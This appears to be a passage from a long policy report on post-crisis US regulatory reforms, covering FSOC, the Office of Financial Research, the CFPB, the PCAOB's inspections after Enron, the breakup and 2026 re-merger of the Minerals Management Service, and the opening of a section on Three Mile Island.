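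FSOC's power to designate nonbanks did not apply, because all three were banks with federal supervisors. The Fed's own review found that examiners had identified 31 weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank that were still unresolved when it failed, but had not forced the bank to fix them. Missing information was therefore not the main problem. Congress had also loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Fed then loosened them further than the law required.

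The failures still count somewhat against the council. Rising interest rates threatened many banks at once, which is the kind of shared danger FSOC exists to identify, and the council could have pressed the regulators to act. When the run came, officials relied on the older agencies. The Treasury secretary, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protected all depositors at the first two banks under a power that existed before 2008, and the GAO report on TARP describes its use during the earlier crisis.

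### The Office of Financial Research

In September 2008 regulators could not quickly find out who had lent to Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse turned a slump into a panic. In response, a group of academics and officials proposed a national institute to collect financial data, and Congress acted on the idea by creating the Office of Financial Research (OFR) within the Treasury. The OFR can subpoena data from financial companies but has apparently never done so.

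The Office of Financial Research had no confirmed director until January 1, 2013, almost two and a half years after Dodd-Frank became law. Its first major clash came that September, when it published a study of risks at asset managers. The industry attacked the study, and the SEC, which regulates asset managers, invited the public to comment on it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council never designated any asset manager as systemically important.

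The Office of Financial Research (OFR) had just over 200 employees at its peak in 2017. The first Trump administration then planned to cut it by about a third, and it grew again under Biden. Large banks fund it through fees, so it does not depend on yearly votes in Congress, but the Treasury secretary strongly influences its size. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to cap its funding in a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the cap did not belong there. The OFR's director has a non-voting seat on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, but the Treasury's list of attendees at the council's September 2026 meeting does not include an OFR director.

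Its data work has been useful but slow. The OFR helped create the legal entity identifier, a code that regulators use to identify the companies on each side of a contract, and more than two million organizations now have one. It has also collected data on repos, the short-term loans against securities that dried up in 2008. The largest gap was in repos that two parties arrange directly, worth some $2 trillion. But the OFR did not adopt a rule to collect regular data on these until May 2024, almost 16 years after Lehman failed.

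### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In a 2007 article, a year before the crisis, Warren had proposed an agency to protect borrowers from dangerous loans, just as existing rules protected them from dangerous toasters. Several bank regulators shared the job of protecting borrowers at the time, but all of them also had to keep banks profitable and sound, so Warren wanted to give the job to one agency with no other mission.

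Congress largely adopted the idea. It moved consumer protection powers from seven agencies into the CFPB, gave the bureau a single director and let it draw money from the Fed, up to a cap, without a yearly vote. Warren led the preparations, and the bureau opened in July 2011. Senate Republicans blocked a permanent director for two more years because they wanted a commission to run the bureau and Congress to control its budget in the normal way.

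From 2014 the CFPB required lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages, which addressed a direct cause of the crisis. By early 2025 it had, by its own count, won about $20 billion in compensation, canceled debts and other relief for consumers, much more than it had cost to run. This sum does not show how much abuse the bureau deterred. The bureau also missed the fake accounts at Wells Fargo, which newspaper reporters and the Los Angeles city attorney exposed before it fined the bank in 2016. Banks complained that compliance costs made some loans more expensive or harder to get, which would offset part of the benefit.

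Having a single director let the bureau act quickly but also made its direction easy to reverse. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. President Trump fired Rohit Chopra on February 1, 2025. As of June 2026, the bureau had not had a confirmed director since, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *President Trump Nominates Brian Johnson to Lead the CFPB* (2026). In April 2025 the administration moved to dismiss about 90 percent of the staff, according to HousingWire, and unions and consumer groups challenged the plan in court. That summer Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return.

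In June 2026 an appeals court blocked a smaller plan for immediate layoffs. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining staff. The bureau and its union then agreed to pause mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026), so confirming one would remove an obstacle to shrinking the agency.

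Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee to lead the bureau, told senators that abolishing it was "not my intention" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026, *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB*). But a bureau spokesperson had said that Johnson would continue its "wind down". The Senate Banking Committee approved the nomination along party lines on September 17 (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

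A clear mission and careful design gave the CFPB a much better first decade than FSOC had, but did not protect it from a president who opposed its work. Funding from the Fed kept it out of yearly budget disputes, though Congress could still lower the cap on that funding with a simple majority.

### Did the industry capture the new system?

The Dodd-Frank Act called for almost 400 rules, and after five years regulators had completed fewer than two-thirds of them. The law gave six agencies until 2011 to restrict bonuses that reward reckless risks at financial companies. They proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but had adopted none by the end of 2024. Banks lobbied hard throughout. In 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank asked Congress to spare banks like his from the stricter rules, and in 2018 Congress did so.

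*FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), from the fund managers' trade body ICI, also applauds FSOC's latest proposal. Johnson was working at Capital One when he was nominated to the CFPB. The bureau had sued the bank in January 2025 and dropped the case the next month. Warren, now a senator, said at his hearing that the bureau needed "watchdogs, not lapdogs", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Delivers Remarks At Hearing Of Trump CFPB Nominee Brian Johnson* (2026).

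Much of this evidence can be explained without capture. Six agencies that must agree on one text would be slow even if no bank lobbied them. The changes of direction in 2017, 2021 and 2025 followed presidential elections, and voters who elect a president hostile to regulation may get weaker regulators as a result. FSOC also voted for tougher guidance in 2023 against the wishes of the companies it might designate. Lobbying probably matters most in details that voters don't see, such as the size at which a bank faces stricter rules.

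Defenders of the 2010 reforms reply that banks became safer anyway, through the older regulators. The largest American banks more than doubled their main capital ratio, from 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent in 2015. Stress tests, in which the Fed estimates a bank's losses in an imaginary recession, helped raise the ratio. They began in 2009 as an emergency measure connected to TARP, and GAO reported that they showed about half of the 19 largest banks needed more capital. Dodd-Frank then required the tests every year. As with cockpit doors, an existing regulator achieved one of the clearest safety gains after the crisis.

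This reply is convincing for the largest banks, which survived the 2020 recession and the bank failures of 2023, though huge government support helped them in 2020. It is weaker for medium-sized banks, as Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed, and for companies outside banking, which only FSOC can bring under the Fed's supervision.

Existing regulators can also loosen what they tightened. In August 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). A month later the Fed voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress-test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but delays the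 response to a new danger. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3 percent of its assets to 5 percent, the average in the first year is only 4 percent. Publishing the models lets outsiders find errors, but it helps banks adjust their holdings to do well on the test without becoming safer.

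## The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron

In 2002, six years before the bank rescue, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a financial regulator with the much narrower job of supervising auditors, the outside accountants who check companies' accounts. Managers draw up the accounts and investors have no practical way to verify them, so public companies must hire an auditor to test the records and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Because the company pays for the audit, an auditor who raises too many objections may lose a client.

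Until 2002 the auditing profession supervised itself. Audit firms inspected one another, usually every three years, and the profession paid for the system (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett 2015, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*). The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after keeping large debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it, and Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte finished its peer review of Andersen and passed the firm.

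A Senate committee approved a reform bill in June 2002. A week later the telephone company WorldCom, also an Andersen client, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, after only three members of Congress voted against the final text.

The act made the PCAOB a private nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two of the five must be certified accountants. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies fund it through a fee based on their market value, so its funding does not depend on the firms it inspects or on a yearly vote in Congress.

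### The first chair and the first inspections

The act gave the SEC 90 days to appoint the board. The SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, first approached Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, who did not want a full-time job. Pitt then approached John Biggs, a former pension fund chief known as a shareholder activist, but turned instead to William Webster, who had led the FBI and the CIA. According to PBS (2002), Senator Paul Sarbanes, one of the act's two sponsors, said Pitt appeared to be bowing to "political and industry pressures" by passing over Biggs.

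The SEC appointed Webster by three votes to two on October 25, three days before the deadline, and left the background checks for later. Six days after the vote, the New York Times reported that Webster had chaired the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a small company facing fraud charges. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) found that the SEC's chief accountant had read troubling details in the company's filings on the morning of the vote and had not told the commissioners. Pitt, the chief accountant and Webster had all resigned by mid-November. According to the SEC Historical Society's *A Rocky Start*, an investigation later cleared Webster of wrongdoing.

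The deadline was only partly to blame. SEC staff had planned to settle on candidates by the end of September, which would have left time for some checks, but the commissioners could not agree on a chair. GAO also criticized them for never agreeing on selection criteria or on who should do what.

The four remaining members started work without a chair. They paid routine expenses themselves until a $20 million Treasury advance arrived, and rented offices that Andersen had just left. In April 2003 they temporarily adopted the profession's existing auditing standards. Their staff built an online registration system in about six months, and the board had registered 598 firms by the legal deadline that October, according to the SEC Historical Society.

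Inspections began in June 2003, less than a year after the act. A team of 20 inspectors examined four audits at each of the Big Four firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The board had hoped to do more, but Accountancy Age's *Delays hit US inspection of Big Four* reported that the lack of a chair and a shortage of inspectors had held it up. Full inspections followed in 2004. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, by comparison, took three years to designate its first companies. The PCAOB had a more concrete task and its own staff, and it didn't need other regulators to agree.

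### How an inspection works

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A typical inspection has five steps:

1. Inspectors choose audits to examine, mostly because they seem risky and sometimes at random. In 2025 they examined 64 at each of the Big Four.
2. They read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the work.
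3. If they find a possible fault, they describe it in a comment form, and the firm responds.
4. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board decides, the firm can ask the SEC to review the findings.
5. The board publishes Part I of the report, which covers individual audits without naming the clients. Part II, on the firm's quality controls, stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

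The most serious findings, listed in Part I.A, mean that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) noted in its latest report on Deloitte.

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. It is not an estimate for all audits, because inspectors favor risky ones. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, and 40 percent of the 100 risky ones and 5 percent of the other 900 are deficient. The true rate is 8.5 percent, but if inspectors choose 50 risky audits and 10 others, they will report a rate of about 34 percent. The reported rate can also change when inspectors change how they choose audits, even if the firm's work stays the same.

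| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | – |
| 2021 | 34% | – |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

The rates for all firms come from the board's staff reports, the last of which is quoted from the website Ciferi. The Big Four rates come from *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) by George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years. Kramer doubts the newest Big Four rate. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent, and chance alone would cause a fall as steep as the actual one about once in 14,000 times. EY's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a year.

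Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the staff had proposed. The four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The board's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of any decision about the firm. Kramer admits that this evidence is circumstantial, and the law keeps the process secret.

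There is also evidence that audits really improved. In September 2025, months before the new chair arrived, the acting chair said that early results showed fewer serious flaws than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). Eight percent of 256 audits is only about 20, so if Kramer's trend had continued, someone would have had to clear another 16 to 24 audits to reach that rate. That is possible, but it would have taken many separate decisions. Inspectors were also still finding faults at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, which had rates of 34 and 33 percent, as Thomson Reuters reported.

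### Do inspections improve audits?

We cannot answer this question from deficiency rates, because they depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett looked instead at how investors react when a company announces its profits. If investors trust the figures more, a profit surprise of a given size should move the share price more.

The board inspected auditors at different times, and companies close their books in different months, so Gipper and colleagues could compare companies whose auditors the board had inspected with companies whose auditors it had not. For the large auditors, they compared 4,289 companies that used American auditors with 579 foreign companies listed in the United States that used foreign auditors. An earnings surprise of 1 percent moved the share price by 3.7 percent before inspections and by about 4.4 percent afterwards, nearly a fifth more.

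Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might have caused this increase in trust, so Gipper and colleagues repeated the test on small American auditors. The board first inspected these auditors over a three-year period that overlapped little with the act's other changes. The researchers again found that trust increased.

The result has some weaknesses. In some versions of the test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, the effect shrank or lost statistical significance, and it returned only when the researchers used six years of data instead of four. Gipper had been a research fellow at the board and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study. Investors' trust could also have risen more than audit quality did.

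Lamoreaux (2016), *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, measures the audits more directly. Some governments barred the board from inspecting auditors in their countries, even those with clients listed in the United States. The study compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, but governments that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, and some of the extra warnings may have come from excessive caution.

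The benefits seem to extend beyond the audits that inspectors examine. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) used a sample covering 55 countries and found that a first inspection improved foreign auditors' work even for clients not listed in the United States.

Other researchers have been more critical. In 2010 Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that companies did not treat the board's reports as a useful guide to audit quality, and that the public learned less about audit firms than it had under peer review. This is compatible with the other results, because pressure to fix faults in private could improve audits even if the published reports are uninformative. Gipper and colleagues quote a 2009 paper that called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional", and critics often complain that it makes auditors produce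 more paperwork rather than better audits. Gipper and colleagues did not estimate whether the benefits exceed the costs.

### KPMG and the stolen lists

Inspections depend on firms not knowing which audits the inspectors will choose. According to the SEC's 2019 order against KPMG, senior people at the firm obtained the board's confidential lists of these audits between 2015 and 2017. A board employee who left for KPMG brought some of the information, and later leaks came from inside the board. KPMG staff then reviewed the working papers for the listed audits to improve them before inspectors arrived. KPMG reported the scheme in 2017 and dismissed several of those involved. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

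The case shows how close the board is to the industry it oversees. The board needs inspectors who understand large audits, and nearly all such people have worked at the large firms or could earn more there. The board did have leverage over KPMG, which would have had little reason to steal the lists if its inspection results had not mattered. But the board failed to protect its own information.

### Slow standards

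The board broke with self-regulation early by deciding that its own staff, rather than the profession, would draft auditing standards. Replacing the temporary standards of 2003 then took much longer than the board expected. In PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*, from May 2004, a founding member listed quality control among the subjects for the coming year. The board adopted a full replacement for the old quality control standards in 2024, which is due to take effect on December 15, 2026.

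That standard is already under revision. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping some of its requirements, including one that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Adopting standards the profession had already written for itself helped the board open on time but left those standards in force for two decades.

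### Who controls the board

Congress tried to protect the board from politics by letting the SEC remove members only for good cause. The president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board's layer and let the rest of the law stand, so the SEC can now dismiss board members at will.

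Every new SEC chair since 2017 has used this freedom or the expiry of members' terms to remake the board. Jay Clayton installed five new members in 2017. Gary Gensler fired the chair in 2021 and told the other members to reapply for their seats. In July 2025 Paul Atkins asked Erica Williams to resign as chair, although her term ran until 2029.

The House of Representatives went further in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC. Inspections would then have depended on a budget that Congress sets every year. The Senate removed the provision.

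The PCAOB has since become smaller and friendlier to the audit firms. Its budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025), and the chair's pay fell by 52 percent. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still confirm (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Demetrios Logothetis, chair since February 2026, spent 47 years at EY (CFO Dive). In August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

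Audit firms had argued that Williams's proposals would burden them and "fundamentally alter the role of auditors", according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. But as with the financial regulators, the change may reflect a presidential election rather than regulatory capture. The new board is not retreating in every area, as Logothetis wants a permanent inspection program for auditors of brokerage firms by early 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. But few of these auditors have the political influence of the Big Four, so inspections of the largest firms are a better test of the board's independence.

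## The breakup of the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP. Eleven workers died, and the well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil over 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, was responsible for the safety of offshore drilling. Less than a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered it split into three parts. In July 2026, one of his successors reunited two of them.

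### Three tasks in one agency

MMS leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, policed their safety and collected royalties, the share of a well's output that a company owes the government as owner of the oil. The agency had roughly 1,600 employees, according to *Reform in Real Time* by Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar.

The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) quotes Salazar as saying that MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions". For example, enforcing safety rules could delay the royalties that MMS collected. If a well produces 20,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the royalty is 18.75 percent, the government earns $300,000 a day, and an inspector who shuts the well for a week delays $2.1 million of revenue. Leasing creates a similar conflict, because companies will pay less for a lease if they expect strict rules.

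Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 after an earlier scandal. The US Geological Survey had been collecting the royalties, and a commission accused it of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Watt wanted MMS to collect the money properly and to unite offshore work that two agencies had shared. A House committee blamed the earlier split for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The 2010 reformers' solution was to divide responsibility, which the 1982 reformers had seen as the problem.

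### Misconduct and weak oversight before the blowout

In September 2008, Interior's inspector general reported on a group of about 50 MMS employees who collected royalties in oil or gas instead of cash. Nine of the 19 employees accused of misconduct had taken gifts from the industry, including trips, event tickets and party invitations. Two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Three senior managers in the royalty division also ignored the rules on former employees and helped two retired colleagues get consulting work from MMS.

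In May 2010, the Interior Department released another report, on the earlier conduct of safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from companies they oversaw, and one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

MMS also failed in ways that had no clear link to gifts. It accepted a BP spill plan that did not explain how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the Gulf's mammals, as The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported. A consultant had warned MMS six years earlier that blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, might not work in deep water, but MMS required no changes. From January 2000 until the day before the explosion, it approved 97 percent of exploration plans in the Gulf without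 a detailed environmental study of the site, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012).

### The breakup

On May 19, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed the order to break up the agency. Royalty collection was easy to separate because it already had its own staff in Colorado, far from the offshore offices near the Gulf. Leasing and safety were much harder to separate from each other, so an interim bureau handled both for another year.

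| From | Leasing | Safety | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| June 2010 | Interim bureau | Interim bureau | Interim bureau |
| October 2010 | Interim bureau | Interim bureau | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| October 2011 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

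Interior met its deadline for the final split with help from a consultant and a task force of more than 65 employees. The consultant had cost about $7 million by November 2011. The task force found 49 points at which leasing and safety staff depended on each other. For example, staff who approved a company's exploration plan needed to see its drilling permits, which the other bureau now handled. Interior wrote agreements and procedures so that the bureaus would keep sharing information. The two bureaus stayed in the same New Orleans building, and a senior official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to solve problems.

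The transition went more smoothly than the Department of Homeland Security's. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs* found no sign of the major disruptions to drilling permits that companies had feared. A moratorium on deepwater drilling and the new safety requirements that followed did interrupt permitting, and Interior issued no new deepwater permit until the end of February 2011.

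### The new safety rules

In October 2010, a year before BSEE opened, the interim bureau, which still handled both leasing and safety, published two major safety rules:

- **The Drilling Safety Rule** set stricter standards for well construction, required more testing of blowout preventers and made companies have independent experts check their designs.
- **The Workplace Safety Rule** required each company to have a safety and environmental management system, a written plan for finding and reducing hazards in its own operations.

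The second rule made an existing industry guideline compulsory. MMS and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had worked on the idea since the early 1990s, and MMS had begun drafting a rule in 2006. Carrigan argues that it took the spill to get the rule finished. Like the bank rescue and the PATRIOT Act, the rule drew on text written before the crisis.

The government's haste led to two defeats in court. A federal court overturned the first drilling moratorium as too broad, and Salazar had to replace it. The court later struck down a June 2010 notice on drilling safety because MMS had skipped the public consultation that the law requires. By then the interim bureau had put many of the same requirements into the Drilling Safety Rule, so the second ruling had little practical effect.

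BSEE strengthened the management rule in 2013 by giving any worker the power to stop dangerous work and requiring independent audits. In 2016 it issued a separate well-control rule with tougher standards for blowout preventers. The first Trump administration loosened parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023.

### Inspectors and management

The government struggled to hire people who understood drilling. New petroleum engineers earned $30,000 to $40,000 a year less at the Interior Department than in the private sector. In December 2011 Congress raised base pay by 25 percent for engineers and some geoscientists in the Gulf region, but not for inspectors. Interior had hired 43 inspectors by March 2012, but its total rose by only 19 because many others left. The new rules also made the job less attractive, since inspectors had to spend more days offshore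 watching tests of blowout preventers.

Inspector training improved. After the spill, only 39 percent of inspectors told the inspector general they had received enough training. In 2011 Interior opened a training center and began its first formal curriculum for inspectors, who had previously learned mainly from senior colleagues. One official thought the new training might be among the reorganization's most important achievements, although the agency could have trained its inspectors without splitting up.

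BSEE was slower to fix its procedures. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still investigated accidents under policies written before Deepwater Horizon. It could not analyze its accident reports for trends, and it had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2011 Interior had made environmental enforcement staff report to headquarters, so that regional managers could not put oil production first. BSEE reversed this in 2015 and did not document why.

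Rusco (2017), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight*, told Congress that an attempt to direct inspectors to the riskiest platforms had failed. Headquarters had developed the method with little advice from experienced regional staff, who learned about key parts of it late, and pilot tests in 2015 exposed its flaws. The failure stemmed from distrust between headquarters and the regions. The reorganization had contributed to that distrust by creating a new headquarters with few relationships with the regions. BSEE had also known since 2012 that it needed measures of its own performance, but by 2017 it had not fully implemented any.

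GAO put Interior's oil and gas management on its High-Risk List in 2011, partly because of the reorganization, and added BSEE's restructuring in 2017. By 2021 BSEE had met all the criteria for removing the restructuring from the list, after a program of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. BSEE therefore took about a decade to become a reasonably well-managed regulator. But in January 2024 GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* still called for stronger enforcement of the deadlines for removing old wells and platforms, which can collapse in storms and leak oil.

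### What accident rates can show

Early figures showed little sign of the drop in accidents that better management should bring. When BSEE proposed its well-control rule in 2015, it counted eight losses of well control in 2013 and seven in 2014, about as many a year as before Deepwater Horizon. A loss of well control is an unplanned flow of oil, gas or other fluids, and most are far smaller than the 2010 blowout.

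Raw accident counts can mislead, because companies drill more wells in some years than in others. If drilling halves and each well is as dangerous as before, accidents should also halve. A fair comparison divides losses of well control by the number of wells, and injuries by hours worked. Even these rates can vary widely by chance. If the true average is seven losses of well control a year, about one year in twelve will have three or fewer without any improvement in safety.

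Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout, because most injuries come from falls and moving equipment. On the day of the explosion, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work.

Spill volumes have the opposite problem, because a single disaster dominates them. Federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years from 1975 to 2009, or about 3,500 a year. Adding the 2010 blowout raises the yearly average to about 139,000 barrels. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama had said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills", which was a fair summary of the record up to then. Because 35 years of low spill volumes preceded the blowout, the absence of another such spill since 2010 is weak evidence that the breakup worked.

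### Did the combined tasks cause the failure?

The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, considered the companies' management failures the immediate cause of the blowout, but thought the agency's structure was partly to blame. In GAO's summary, the commission concluded that MMS had concentrated on revenue and energy development, which weakened its ability to set and enforce safety rules. It also found that MMS lacked money and technical expertise. It recommended an independent safety agency within Interior, led by a director with a fixed term, and an industry safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

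Carrigan disputes the structural part of this explanation. Royalty and safety staff worked in different states and had different professions, so he doubts that the royalty staff corrupted the safety staff. The worst scandals were in the royalty division. That division complained that it could not get production data from the offshore staff, which suggests that the safety side hindered revenue collection rather than the reverse.

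Carrigan puts more weight on political pressure. From 1995 Congress encouraged deepwater drilling by waiving royalties, and in March 2010 Obama announced an expansion of offshore exploration. Carrigan also counted the congressional hearings at which the agency or its successors testified, some of which covered several topics.

| Period | All hearings | Covering regulation | Covering revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
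| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The only hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009 was mostly about drilling on land. An agency that hears constantly about lost royalties and almost never about safety will probably neglect safety, however it is organized.

Splitting an agency also makes coordination harder, because staff must get information they need from another agency. The 49 links between leasing and safety show this need. Before the spill, Congress had considered bills to combine more of Interior's oil and gas work because poor coordination was losing royalties. Carrigan concludes that the breakup was largely symbolic, since it made an existing division official and left working practices much the same.

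The case is convincing for royalties but weaker for leasing. Leasing and safety staff worked closely together near the Gulf, in a single program with both aims, so distance could not protect safety from leasing. The Lake Charles report also shows that misconduct reached the safety inspectors. The Regulatory Review article adds that Carrigan found that federal agencies that combine regulation with other tasks perform worse on average, though he thinks this may be because the tasks are hard to coordinate. He also argues that congressional oversight would probably have revealed any harm to safety, but Congress wanted more drilling and had little reason to look for such harm.

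In both accounts, the government wanted oil and revenue more than strict safety rules. They differ on whether a separate regulator could have resisted that pressure. BSEE's record partly supports Carrigan's view, because many of the old weaknesses survived for years after the split. But BSEE lacked the fixed-term director and the independence in law that the commission had recommended.

Carrigan also sees an advantage in symbolic reform, which satisfies the public without committing the government to a policy that people will soon regret. By March 2011, Americans again favored energy production over environmental protection, by nine percentage points. But opinion in quiet times is not necessarily a better guide than opinion after a disaster, because people may forget about a rare danger when nothing has gone wrong recently.

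### The merger of 2026

A secretary's order had created the two bureaus, so another order was enough to abolish them. In April 2026 the Trump administration announced its plan to merge them. On July 8 senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether a merger would weaken oversight, according to Rep. Jared Huffman's office in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order two days later, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

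The order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, combines BOEM and BSEE but keeps royalty collection separate. This restores the structure of the interim bureau of late 2010, not that of MMS. Burgum's main reason was that the two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff. The order also attributes the 2010 disaster to failures by companies and not to the organization of MMS, whereas the commission faulted both.

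*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC, objects that putting leasing and safety in one agency creates dangerous conflicts of interest. It credits the commission with recommending the split, but Salazar had ordered it almost eight months before the commission reported. The conflict is still a reasonable concern, because the order to recombine the agencies lists "energy dominance" among the priorities that the merger should advance. A single director must now weigh that aim against safety, whereas BSEE's director could argue for safety alone.

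The merger did not itself relax any safety rule. According to the order, the well-control and safety management requirements remained in full force in July 2026. Interior carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. That count does not show how safe the operations were, and the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. offshore oil and gas inspection program* (2021) had advised BSEE to focus less on inspecting every platform and more on the riskiest operations.

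The new agency has until April 2027 to settle its structure and until July 2027 to report on its inspection program. In late August its first leader, acting director Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for the oil services company Halliburton, according to *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026). Halliburton had cemented the well that blew out in 2010. Officials who hope to work for the industry have a reason to avoid offending it, and neither the breakup nor the merger removed that incentive, though one such move does not prove regulatory capture.

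## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling water. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped from the plant.

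A valve had stuck in the same way in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to those at Three Mile Island.

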